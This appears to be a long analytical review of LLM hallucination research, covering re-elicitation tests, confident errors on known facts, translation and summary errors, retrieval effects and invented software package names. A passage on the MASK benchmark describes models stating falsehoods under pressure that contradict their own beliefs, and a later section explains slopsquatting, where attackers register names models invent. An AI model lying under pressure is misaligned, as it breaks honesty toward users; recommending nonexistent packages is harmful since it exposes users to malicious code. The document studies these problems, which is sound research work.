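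Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5's answers more accurate overall, but it reduced the average drop in accuracy under the three most damaging changes to words only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Romanou and colleagues also found that the altered prompts made the written reasoning worse, so an error in reading the question may carry through the steps that follow.

They estimate that altering the prompt accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in whether the commercial models' answers were right, and for about half in most of the open models. The rest comes from some questions being consistently harder than others. They ran each version of a question only once, so their estimate also includes any changes that would have occurred if they had repeated the same prompt, and they treat it as an upper bound on the effect of the alterations.

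## Whether a recovered answer shows that the model knew

Suppose a model says that the Aldermere bridge opened in 1913, but gives the right year, 1931, when a user rephrases the question. The second answer doesn't by itself show that the model knew the date and failed to recall it the first time, because a model guessing between a handful of dates would also eventually give the right one.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this behaviour, which is partly why "confabulation" has two meanings. Farquhar and colleagues use the word for arbitrary answers, such as those about sotorasib. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* attributes such answers to a lack of knowledge, because a model that gives incompatible answers to one question seems to have no stable belief about it. Kim and colleagues treat the knowledge as accessible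 if any equivalent prompt produces the right answer, so on their view the sotorasib answers are a sign of knowledge. They keep "confabulation" for errors that persist across all equivalent prompts, following doctors who use it for the false stories that some patients with brain damage tell to fill gaps in their memory.

### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When a model answered wrongly, they asked again using up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings. One setting was greedy decoding, and the other four combined a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7 with a strict or loose rule for excluding unlikely tokens.

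The term "semantic illusion" for a recoverable error comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

These are the results with ten paraphrases, as shares of the questions that the models first got wrong:

| Instructions | Right at least once | Never right, always confident | Never right, doubt expressed at least once |
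|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The fourth instruction almost eliminated confident errors on questions the model never answered correctly. Most of these errors therefore came from questions to which the model would answer "I don't know" if the prompt allowed it. The other three instructions told the model to give only a short answer, which left little room to express doubt. This result fits the theory that models guess when the task rewards guessing.

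The drop from 36% to 4% is less impressive than it looks, because a single "I don't know" moves a question out of the confident group. If a model had a 5% chance of expressing doubt on each of ten attempts, it would do so at least once on about 40% of questions, but a user who asked only once would still nearly always get a confident falsehood.

The test helps developers choose a fix. If a model has the right answer but doesn't always produce it, a simple change to the prompt might be enough. If it doesn't have the answer, developers have to supply it, for example by retrieving documents. Of the 91 papers in Kim and colleagues' audit, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those hadn't checked whether the errors survived rewording.

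### How often a guess would pass

A question counts as recoverable if the model answers at least one of its 30 paraphrases correctly, and most recoverable questions had only a few correct answers. For the median recoverable question, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly (about five) and Llama 13% (about four).

A model that answers a question correctly 15% of the time has an 80% chance of at least one right answer in ten independent tries, and over 99% in 30. Checking for at least one right answer therefore can't distinguish a model that has weakly learned a fact from one that guesses it 15% of the time.

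A guess is more likely to pass for knowledge when there are fewer plausible answers. If a model knows nothing about a birthday and picks among 365 dates at random, it has about a 3% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. If the question asks only for the month, the chance is 58%. With a yes-or-no question, it would almost always be right at least once. The model is equally ignorant in all three cases, but it would usually pass a test that requires only one correct answer in the last two.

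The Moses example also differs from a typical recoverable error because most people who fall for it would reliably name Noah if asked directly whose ark it was. A model that gives the right date in four wordings out of 30 has not shown comparable reliability.

Kim and colleagues say in their definitions that they use "knowledge" loosely, that nobody can verify from outside whether a model has it, and that their test measures only whether some prompt produces the right answer. A lucky guess therefore counts as accessible knowledge. This becomes a problem when they infer that the model has the relevant information and applies it inconsistently.

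### How far the defences go

Kim and colleagues offer several reasons to think that the test measures something real. One is that their paraphrases don't give the answer away. To check this, they compared the probability of the right answer, A, after a paraphrase, V, with its probability after the original question, Q:

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

If a paraphrase doubled the probability of the right answer, ΔI would be 0.69 with natural logarithms. The observed values centred near zero, both for recoverable questions and for those the model never answered correctly.

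This is good evidence that the paraphrases don't hint at the right answer, but it isn't evidence against the model getting it by luck. If paraphrases leave the probability of the right answer about the same on average, they don't generally help the model recall it either, and a right answer might just be another draw with the same chance of being right. But some paraphrases may help while others do harm, and an average change near zero would hide both effects.

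Another defence of the labels is that they are stable. Kim and colleagues found that labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The labels also agreed 85% of the time across Llama's decoding settings, even though the wording of its answers matched only 34% of the time.

This rules out the simplest version of the luck objection. If a model guessed every answer with a success rate of 0.1, about 65% of its errors would look recoverable after ten attempts, close to the actual 62%. But that figure would rise to 96% after 30 attempts, so the labels would not have settled as they did.

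The labels would be stable, however, if the model were guessing on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Suppose a model knows nothing, 60% of the questions have six equally plausible answers, and the other 40% have 500. It would correct about 51% of its errors within ten attempts and 62% within 30. The kappa between the labels after ten attempts and those after 30 would be about 0.78, and the typical recoverable question would have a success rate of 17%. Pure guessing can therefore come close to both the kappa and the success rate that Kim and colleagues found. Real questions aren't so neatly divided, but the example shows that labels can be stable even when the model doesn't know the answers.

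The third defence is that recoverable errors are easier to repair. Kim and colleagues applied published methods for reducing hallucinations. Seven of these relied on estimates of the model's uncertainty, and on average they corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors that they detected, compared with 3.9% of the errors labelled unrecoverable. The methods were given only the original question, not the paraphrases used to label the errors, so the gap doesn't follow from the definitions alone. It also appeared in methods that don't use paraphrasing.

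The labels therefore predict which errors are easier to fix, but chance alone would also produce a gap. A repair that only makes the model answer again will sometimes correct an error on a question with a success rate of 0.15, but hardly ever on one with a rate near zero. The 29.5% is higher than the typical success rate, so the repairs may have done more than give the model another try. It is hard to be sure, because a few questions with high success rates could pull the average well above the median, and each method's figure covers only the errors it detected. Asking the same questions again without any repair would show how much the methods added.

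Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors, far more than the other methods did. If those errors came from missing facts, outside knowledge should have corrected more of them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often didn't contain the needed facts.

### A guessing baseline for each question

The test doesn't estimate how often the model would give the right answer without knowing anything about the particular subject. A researcher could estimate this by replacing the name in the question with similar made-up names and counting how often the same answer appears.

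Suppose a model gives the right answer to three questions about the Aldermere bridge in 15% of paraphrases:

| Question | Right answer | Frequency with the bridge's name | Frequency with made-up names |
|---|---|---|---|
| What year did it open? | 1931 | 15% | 1% |
| What is it made of? | Stone | 15% | 15% |
| Does it carry a railway? | No | 15% | 60% |

The success rates are the same, but they mean different things. The model gives 1931 far more often for this bridge than for others, so it has probably learned something connecting the bridge to that year. Its answers about the material show no sign that it knows what the bridge is made of. The bridge's name makes the model less likely to be right about the railway, so it may have learned something false or confused the bridge with another.

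Four right answers in 30 attempts would be strong evidence that the model wasn't just guessing if the baseline were 1%, but not if it were 15%. Assuming the attempts are independent, a guessing model would get at least four right less than once in a thousand times with the lower baseline, and about two times in three with the higher one.

If the real name sounds Welsh, the made-up names in the baseline should too. Otherwise the comparison would count a reasonable inference from the name as a memory. The instructions would also have to require an answer, since a model may decline to answer more often when it has never seen the name. Similar paraphrases tend to produce similar answers, so 30 of them provide less evidence than 30 independent attempts. And in a test with thousands of questions, some guesses will beat the baseline by chance.

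The model could succeed well above the baseline rate and still be unreliable, because a user who asks about the bridge once has an 85% chance of getting the wrong year.

### Errors on facts that a model usually gets right

Adi Simhi and her collaborators first looked for facts that a model gets right every time, then for harmless changes to the prompt that make it answer wrongly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) described confident errors of this kind, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied them with a wider range of prompts.

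To establish knowledge, they placed three worked examples before each question and collected six answers, one by greedy decoding and five at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the model as knowing a fact only if all six answers matched the answer key exactly. These are the results in *HACK* for base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B:

| Question set | Right six times | Right one to five times | Never right |
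|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65–67% | 3–4% | 29–32% |
| Natural Questions | 31–35% | about 5% | 60–64% |

Simhi and colleagues found very few questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, whereas Kim and colleagues found that most wrong answers became correct in at least one attempt. The two experiments used different questions and prompts, but much of the contrast probably comes from how the attempts were made. Simhi and colleagues repeated a single prompt six times at a low temperature, while Kim and colleagues made more attempts and also changed the wording.

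Simhi and colleagues then replaced the three examples with one and added a short introduction. Some of these introductions told the model to be accurate, some imitated ordinary users, and some adopted a persona. Another described two students, Alice and Bob, who needed only to pass a difficult test, and contained deliberate typing errors. The models gave wrong answers to 4–6% of the TriviaQA questions whose answers they had known, and to 7–14% of such questions in Natural Questions.

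In one case, Llama had answered six times that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it said the Arctic fox. After a similar instruction, Mistral changed its answer about the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Neither instruction gave the model a reason to change its answer.

Such errors are fairly rare compared with ordinary ignorance. With the realistic introductions, Llama got about 3% of the questions in each set wrong despite having known the answer. It had never given the right answer to 31% of the questions in TriviaQA and 64% of those in Natural Questions.

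#### How confident the errors were

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most likely one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In *HACK*, between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts counted as certain, depending on the model, questions and measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found 10–40% with two introductions, the one about Alice and Bob and another in the voice of a child working on a school project.

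The percentages are shares of a small group. The base version of Mistral made confident errors, as measured by token probability, on roughly 1% of the known facts in TriviaQA and 4% in Natural Questions.

The wrong answers counted as "certain" also vary widely in probability. Simhi and colleagues give one example from each of six models. The first-token probabilities were 0.89 to 0.99 in the three post-trained models, but only 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49 in the three base models. A low first-token probability can understate a model's certainty, because the same answer can begin in several ways, and samples from these base models did mostly agree in meaning.

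Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct. When asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, Gemma answered "species richness", which is more accurate than the answer key's "biodiversity". Its post-trained version was marked wrong for naming Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played the part in the 2018 remake, and June Lockhart, the expected answer, played it in the original series. The other four examples seem to be real mistakes, such as naming J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book. The problem may be less common than these examples suggest, since Simhi and colleagues removed 10–45% of the apparent errors with automatic filters and found only one wrong verdict among 40 that they checked by hand for *HACK*.

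#### Whether they are noise

Confident errors recurred on the same questions under different introductions more often than chance would predict, which suggests they aren't just accidents of the prompt. Simhi and colleagues compared the child and Alice-Bob introductions by dividing the number of questions with a confident error under both by the number with one under either. For Llama on TriviaQA, using token probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with 4% for random groups of errors of the same size.

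This shows that the errors are not pure noise, but it is weaker evidence about confidence. The least certain errors also overlapped, by 18%. Any group that researchers select by a fairly stable score will overlap more than a random group, so it is fairer to compare the 27% overlap among confident errors with this 18% than with the overlap of a random group. Confident errors are then more persistent, but not dramatically so.

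The errors also differ between models. Simhi and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped by only 9–16% on facts that both models knew. Like the small overlap that Tan and colleagues found, this is evidence against common misconceptions as the main cause of the errors.

#### What six right answers establish

Requiring six correct answers out of six is a much stricter test than requiring one out of ten or more. A model with a success rate of 0.15 would pass it about once in 90,000 tries. But the low temperature makes the test easier to pass. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 and a single wrong answer has the other 0.2, greedy decoding will give the right answer, and five samples at temperature 0.5 will all be right about 74% of the time.

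A model can also pass the test with a default guess that happens to be correct. A model that gives "Paris" as the birthplace of every obscure French novelist will be right six times out of six about any novelist born there. If a new introduction then makes it say "Lyon", the test would record a hallucination despite knowledge, although the model never knew the birthplace. The baseline with made-up names would expose the guess, because the model would answer "Paris" for those too.

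Simhi and colleagues tried to validate their categories by steering, or altering a model's internal activity as it answers. They calculated the average difference between the model's activity for right answers and for wrong ones, then added it to the model's activity on new questions. On TriviaQA this corrected 13–21% of errors on known facts and 5–7% of errors on facts the model had never got right. They argue that steering adds no facts, so it can correct an error only if the model already has the knowledge.

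The gap supports the distinction between the two groups, but the argument goes too far. An answer that a model gave six times under a slightly different prompt is likely to remain a strong candidate, so even a disturbance unrelated to truth might bring it back. If steering does depend on existing knowledge, the 5–7% means that the model knew some of the "unknown" facts.

### Degrees of knowledge

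The cases so far don't fit well into two categories, "known" and "unknown". Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used four in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a model each question several times, with a different set of worked examples in the prompt each time. A fact is "highly known" if greedy decoding always gives the right answer, and "maybe known" if it does so with only some sets of examples. A fact is "weakly known" if greedy decoding never gives the right answer but random sampling sometimes does, and "unknown" if neither ever does.

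This scale is more informative than a single recovery. A question that a model gets right in four wordings out of 30 would be "maybe known" or "weakly known", a much lower grade than the facts Simhi and colleagues started from. But the lowest grades have the same weakness as the re-elicitation test, because without a baseline "weakly known" includes lucky guesses.

A model may also have information that none of its answers reveal. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues define knowledge as how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. The score can come from the probabilities the model gives to the answers or from a classifier applied to its internal activity. If the classifier ranks the answers better than the probabilities do, they say the model has hidden knowledge. In some cases the classifier ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones, yet the model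 didn't produce it once in 1,000 samples.

A model may have stored a fact even if it never answers the question correctly, and it may answer correctly once without having stored the fact. Kim and colleagues allow for the first possibility by describing the share of errors that were never right on any attempt as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge. They also found that two methods that use a model's internal activity corrected a few of these errors. However, one of these methods chooses from a list of candidate answers, and they note that the list itself may supply the right answer.

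### Telling a mistake from a lie

Whether a false statement is a lie also depends on whether the model knew the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues treat lying in pursuit of a reward as a separate mechanism from arbitrary error. A model that says the bridge opened in 1913 is lying only if it has the information that this is false, and one right answer in ten wordings is weak evidence that it does.

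*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025), which is designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy, ascribes a belief to a model only if the model answers consistently. Ren and colleagues ask about the same fact several times without giving the model a reason to lie, and if the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. They also ask for a statement under pressure to say something false, for example by telling the model to protect a company's reputation. They count that statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief.

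Suppose three models all give 1913 under pressure as the year the bridge opened. In neutral prompts, the first consistently gives 1931, the second consistently gives 1913, and the third gives several different years. By this standard, only the first has lied. The second is honest but wrong, and the third has no belief to contradict. Most of Kim and colleagues' recoverable errors would be like the third model's, since only a small minority of wordings produce the right answer.

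The errors in *HACK* are harder to classify. The models had given the right answer six times, which looks like a belief, and then contradicted it. Simhi and colleagues call these hallucinations "dishonest", meaning that the answer doesn't match the model's internal knowledge. This is a weaker condition than lying, which also requires some reason to say the false thing. An instruction to be accurate provides no such reason. The Alice-Bob introduction does give the model an excuse to do badly, but it produced only slightly more errors than the instructions to be truthful (13.9% of known facts against 11.9% for Llama on Natural Questions). Most of these errors therefore look like failures of recall.

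Consistent answers are not conclusive either. The model may be repeating a favourite guess, as with the French novelists. It may also be lying, because a model that had learned to give the same false answer to every neutral prompt would appear to believe it.

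## Errors about a text the model was given

Suppose a user pastes in an article that gives 1931 as the year the Aldermere bridge opened, and the model's summary gives 1913. The model may have misread the article, used a date from its training instead, or sampled an unlikely token. A gap in the training text can't explain the mistake, because the date is in the prompt.

A model that has been given a text can still lack something it needs to use it. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK ten times out of ten, although the whole word was in its prompt. Translating a sentence takes knowledge of two languages, which the sentence doesn't supply.

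When the article is in the prompt, a right answer on a second attempt doesn't show that the model had stored the date, because the model may have taken 1931 from the article rather than from its training.

### One extra word in a translation

Researchers first studied these errors in machine translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used "hallucination" for translations with no connection to the source text. According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of the work, the researchers took German sentences that a system translated reasonably well into English, added a single token to each and translated them again. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it had almost no words in common with the old one.

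The system could be made to hallucinate on 73% of the sentences with greedy decoding and on 48% with beam search, which keeps several partial translations and chooses between them later. The figure was about 15% for a small model built on the Transformer, the design that most language models now use.

These figures don't measure the chance that one particular token would ruin a translation. The researchers took tokens from a set of 300 words of varying frequency, plus punctuation marks, and used four positions in the sentence. If they tried every word in every position, each sentence had at least 1,200 chances to fail. With an independent 0.1% risk each time, about 70% of sentences would fail at least once.

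Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguished hallucinations that appear when the source sentence is altered from "natural" ones, which appear without alteration. They suspected that the first kind affects sentences a model has memorised. To test this, they trained ten models on different random subsets of 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. They considered a pair memorised if the models trained on it translated it much better than the models trained without it.

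The researchers then put each of 30 common words in front of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others chosen at random. At least one of the words caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences, but in only one of the others. Those 51 sentences produced 431 hallucinations, or about eight each, so most of the words caused no hallucination in a typical vulnerable sentence. The choice of word was noise, but memorisation seems to have made certain sentences consistently fragile. The effect was much smaller when the researchers measured memorisation by counting only translations that matched the reference exactly. By that measure, eight memorised sentences produced hallucinations, compared with four of the others.

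To study natural hallucinations, Raunak and colleagues added about 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to a translation model's training data. In one version, they paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 different, unrelated German sentences. The resulting model translated a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation as a remark about a football player's victory. In another version, they paired each of 21 German sentences with 1,000 unrelated English ones, and the model often produced repetitive loops, according to *Hallucination*. A model can therefore learn from faulty training data to ignore the text in its prompt, and the type of fault affects what it writes instead.

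### Replacing a bad translation

In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) looked for hallucinations in ordinary translations, without tampering with the source or the training data. They trained a German-English model, used it to translate about 1.3 million new sentences, and had professional translators examine 3,415 of the results, most of them chosen because an automatic test had flagged them as suspicious. Of these translations, only 294 were hallucinations, and 60% were correct.

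Guerreiro and colleagues then took 200 translations in which the model had low confidence, generated ten alternatives for each, and used an automatic quality scorer to pick the best one. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. The researchers concluded that most hallucinations come from "bad luck" during generation, not from a deep defect in the model.

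The improvement comes partly from choosing the best of ten alternatives. Almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct, so the method must have fixed a little over three quarters of the wrong ones. Ten alternatives would achieve this if each had a 14% chance of being right and the scorer always picked a right one when there was one. The model could therefore have been wrong far more often than right on the sentences it first mistranslated.

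Guerreiro and colleagues generated the alternatives with Monte Carlo dropout rather than ordinary random sampling. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the model on each run, so each alternative came from a slightly different model. Ordinary sampling might have repaired more or fewer of the errors.

Still, a recovered translation is much better evidence of ability than a recovered date, because a model has practically no chance of translating a whole sentence correctly by luck.

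Translations with no connection to the source were the hardest to repair. In one, a German sentence inviting hotel guests to open their windows and admire the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Only four of the 44 different translations of this kind were exact copies of sentences in the training data, but the others contained long stretches of text that occurred there often. These errors therefore seem to come more from patterns learned in training than from chance.

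The balance between consistent errors and chance errors may differ in other tasks. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) notes that hallucinations are much rarer in translation than in summaries or answers to questions, possibly because translation allows less freedom. They are so rare that *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) again used added tokens, along with misspellings and random capitals, to produce enough to study.

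### Summarising the same document again

Suppose a leaderboard reports that 10% of a model's summaries contain an unsupported claim. The model might make this error on the same 10% of documents every time, or it might have a one in ten chance of making it on any document. In the second case, if the model summarized each document ten times, about 65% of the documents would get at least one bad summary. A leaderboard that uses one summary per document can't distinguish these cases. Researchers conventionally evaluate only one summary per document, according to *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues, 2026).

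Bhatnagar and colleagues had a Llama model summarise one news article 100 times with the same prompt and settings. They compared each summary with a reference summary using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The researchers define a model's stability on a document as

stability = 1 − (highest score − lowest score)

which gives 0.70 for this article. They applied the method to three models and three types of document, using more than 28,000 summaries, and found significant differences between the models.

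Stability measures how much the quality of the summaries varies, not whether a false claim recurs. If ten summaries all score 0.9 for agreement with the article, their stability is 1, whether each invents a different fact or all invent the same one. Summaries can also get different scores because they emphasise different true details.

Kuhn and colleagues' experiment with CoQA, in which the model read a passage before answering, gives a more direct clue about whether errors recur. On questions the model got wrong, its ten answers to each had an average of 1.77 distinct meanings. Since the answers to every question have at least one meaning, at most 77% of these questions can have had two or more, so all ten answers meant the same thing on at least 23%.

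Wrong answers varied more on TriviaQA, where the model had no passage to read, than on the set with passages. But the two sets contain different questions, and those about a passage may have fewer plausible answers. A fair comparison would use the same questions with and without the passage.

The evidence on factual errors is much stronger, because Tan and colleagues counted repeated errors directly. But they used short quiz and science questions, so their finding that larger models make about as many repeated errors as smaller ones may not hold for summaries.

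Repeated errors in summaries are also harder to count because someone has to find the unsupported claims first. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested four versions of an automatic checker on answers about heart treatment, running each version three times. A single run found 36–41% of the 59 hallucinations that an audit later confirmed. Three runs together found 71–80%, but only about 12% of those appeared in the results of all three.

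A checker like this could make a repeated error look like one that changes between summaries. If it catches an unsupported claim 40% of the time, independently on each occasion, and a model makes the same claim in two summaries, the checker will flag both only 16% of the time. It will flag just one of them 48% of the time, as if the model had made the error in only one summary.

### When a search supplies the text

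Many products search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An answer can then change because the model received different documents.

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a working assistant that answers questions about software products and decides what to search for. They asked it 739 questions ten times each. It found the page with the answer in all ten runs for 50.9% of the questions and in at least one run for 69.4%. For the 18.5% of questions in between, whether the model saw the right page depended on the run.

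An automatic judge rated about 24% of the pairs of answers to the same question as differing in content. In 44% of these differing pairs, the two runs first diverged in their searches, often because one made more searches at the start. In another 18%, the searches appeared to match and only the answers differed. In 185 pairs from this last group, the two answers contradicted each other. For example, one answer said that users can't reset a production sandbox, a type of software environment, and another said that they can, with caution.

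At least one answer in each contradictory pair is presumably wrong, but not all 185 pairs show a model misreading the same text. Gupta and colleagues also included pairs in this group if neither run searched for anything, or if the search terms were merely very similar. The pairs may also come from only a few questions. If ten answers to one question split five against five, they produce 25 contradictory pairs, so eight such questions could account for all 185.

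A system can find the right page and still make claims that the documents don't support. A simpler system that searched only once found the right page about as often as the assistant did, but the judge rated 96% of its claims as supported by the documents, compared with 83% of the assistant's. Gupta and colleagues didn't check the judge's ratings against human ratings, and they don't report how often the same unsupported claim recurred across the ten runs.

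*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on reworded questions to separate the effect of the search from that of the wording. The model received either documents from a new search for each wording or the documents found for the original question. On TriviaQA, its answers agreed 78% of the time with new searches and 89% with fixed documents. Across six sets of questions, fixing the documents removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement.

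The model used greedy decoding, so most of the remaining disagreement presumably came from the wording, although some paraphrases may have changed the question.

A new search can also return the same passages in a different order. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because its measure of overlap ignores order and the searches usually returned different documents. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question changes many answers, but we can't use that result to estimate how much passage order matters, because options are candidate answers rather than evidence.

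### How retrieval can make a persistent error changeable

Ganesh and colleagues added retrieval to their tests of 16 models on Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER. For each of ten paraphrases of a question, a program searched Wikipedia for pages with matching words. With retrieval, the models consistently answered more questions correctly, but many errors that had been consistent now varied between paraphrases. Fewer errors went from varying to consistent.

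The Aldermere bridge shows how this can happen. Suppose that without a search the model answers 1913 to every wording, and that with a search it uses any date it finds on the page:

| Wording | Page found | Answer without search | Answer with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Aldermere bridge open? | History of the bridge, with the date 1931 | 1913 | **1931** |
| The Aldermere bridge opened in which year? | History of the bridge, with the date 1931 | 1913 | **1931** |
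| In what year did the Aldermere bridge enter service? | Timetable for a bus service over the bridge | 1913 | 1913 |
| What year did the Aldermere bridge come into use? | Rules on the use of the bridge by lorries | 1913 | 1913 |

Accuracy rises from 0% to 50%, and a repeated error becomes recoverable. The model still tends to answer 1913 when the page gives no date. It got 1931 from the page, though someone who saw only the answers might conclude that it had memorized the right date and sometimes failed to recall it. Repeating the third wording wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same wording would retrieve the same timetable.

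One of Ganesh and colleagues' real examples follows this pattern. Without retrieval, a model usually said that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. When retrieval was added, some paraphrases of the prompt led to a page with the correct year, 1989, and the model gave that year. Others led to different pages, and the model still answered 1992. The chance that two paraphrases would produce the same answer fell from 0.82 to 0.45. Retrieval can also make a model's correct answers less reliable. In another example, a model usually identified a boxing trainer's team correctly without retrieval. The prompt was so vague that its paraphrases led to a variety of pages, some of them irrelevant, and the model began to make mistakes.

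To see whether the search explained the changes more generally, the researchers counted the questions for which at least two paraphrases found different documents. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Answers with retrieval | Wiki-FACTOR | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently right | 29% | 89% |
| Consistently wrong | 46% | 91% |
| Changeable | 70% | 94% |

On Wiki-FACTOR, answers were clearly more likely to change when the documents changed. On FEVER, the documents changed for nearly every question, including those the model always answered correctly, so document changes explain little about which answers changed. For OPT-13B, the documents changed slightly more often for questions it always answered correctly (92%) than for those whose answers changed (89%).

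Even the Wiki-FACTOR result is a correlation. A vague prompt could lead to varied searches and also make the model unsure of its answer, whatever documents it receives. Giving the model the same documents with every paraphrase would test this. Both benchmarks also test knowledge of the world, so the experiment shows how retrieval affects factual errors, not how often the models contradicted the pages they received.

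## Invented software packages: errors that recur across runs and models

Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Invented packages are much easier to count than unsupported claims in a summary, because researchers can check every name against the registry.

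Recurrence also matters more for invented packages than for most errors. Anyone can register an unused package name, so an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models invent and wait for users to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, and it works only if models keep inventing the same name. Bar Lanyado tested the idea by publishing a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented, huggingface-cli. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the package had 30,000 downloads in three months, though some of these may have been automated.

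The counts aren't exact. A Python program can refer to a package by a different name from the one in the registry. For example, programs import PyYAML with the line "import yaml". A checker that looks up the wrong kind of name may count correct code as an error. A checker will also miss an error if the model recommends a package that exists but does something else. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) describes a model that recommended the package pywfm for reading oscilloscope files, but the real pywfm has nothing to do with oscilloscopes.

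### Running the same prompts ten more times

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, gave 16 models thousands of programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. The models produced 576,000 pieces of code and named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% didn't exist. Many of these were repeats, leaving 205,474 different invented names. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by the commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for the open models.

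To see whether the inventions recurred, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 random prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. This test covered four models and only Python. They report the shares of names that never returned, returned more than once and returned every time, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| Times the original name returned in ten runs | Share of invented names |
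|---|---|
| Never | 39% |
| Once | about 3% |
| Two to nine times | about 15% |
| Every time | 43% |

For all four models, the number of times an invented name returned in ten runs peaked at zero and at ten. If every name had a 50% chance of returning on each run, only about one in a thousand would return all ten times, and equally few would never return. The models must therefore have been very likely to repeat some invented names and very unlikely to repeat others.

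The 43% are repeated errors, but the 39% could include both shifting and recoverable errors. If a prompt leads a model to choose at random among 100 invented names, the first name it gives has about a 90% chance of not returning in ten more runs, even though the model invents a package every time.

The two peaks may also come partly from how Spracklen and colleagues collected the names. In the main experiment, the model wrote code at a temperature of 0.7. Then, at a temperature of 0.01, it was asked separately which packages the code needed and which would help with the original task. At 0.01, the model picks a name with a probability of 0.5 over one with 0.4 practically every time. If the rerun used the same settings, the model would have given almost the same list for the original task on every run, whereas its answers about the code could have changed with the code. Spracklen and colleagues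 don't give the temperatures for the rerun or say which request each name came from. The 43% may therefore overstate how often names recur at ordinary temperatures.

Still, most invented names don't seem to depend on chance in sampling. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that greedy decoding lowered the share of invented Python packages only from 24.7% to 19.3%. When Spracklen and colleagues prevented their models from choosing improbable tokens, the share rose slightly. An invented name is therefore often the most probable one. But these are overall rates, and they don't show whether the models invented the same names under both settings.

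Models can also recommend packages that they would reject if asked directly. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether various real and invented names were valid Python packages. Three were right more than 75% of the time, while the fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. The three models may have had information about which packages exist and not used it when recommending one. Or they may simply have rejected names that rarely or never appeared in their training text, which is a good rule of thumb even without a reliable memory of the registry.

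### Names that several models invent

Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the different invented names each came from only one model. This percentage counts a name once no matter how often models invent it, so it can be high even if models often share errors. Suppose five models each invent the same name 100 times, and nine other names appear once each. Then 90% of the names each come from only one model, but they account for less than 2% of the errors.

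Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The paper's fourth version, from November 2026, replaced old lists of packages with repeated checks of the live registries. It reports that the models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough because Churilov took the package names from the models' code instead of asking the models to list them separately.

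All five models invented 104 of the same names. Adding up Churilov's counts shows how much these names contribute to the total:

| Invented names | Number of names | Mentions | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented by all five models | 104 | 2,699 | 26 |
| All others | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 |

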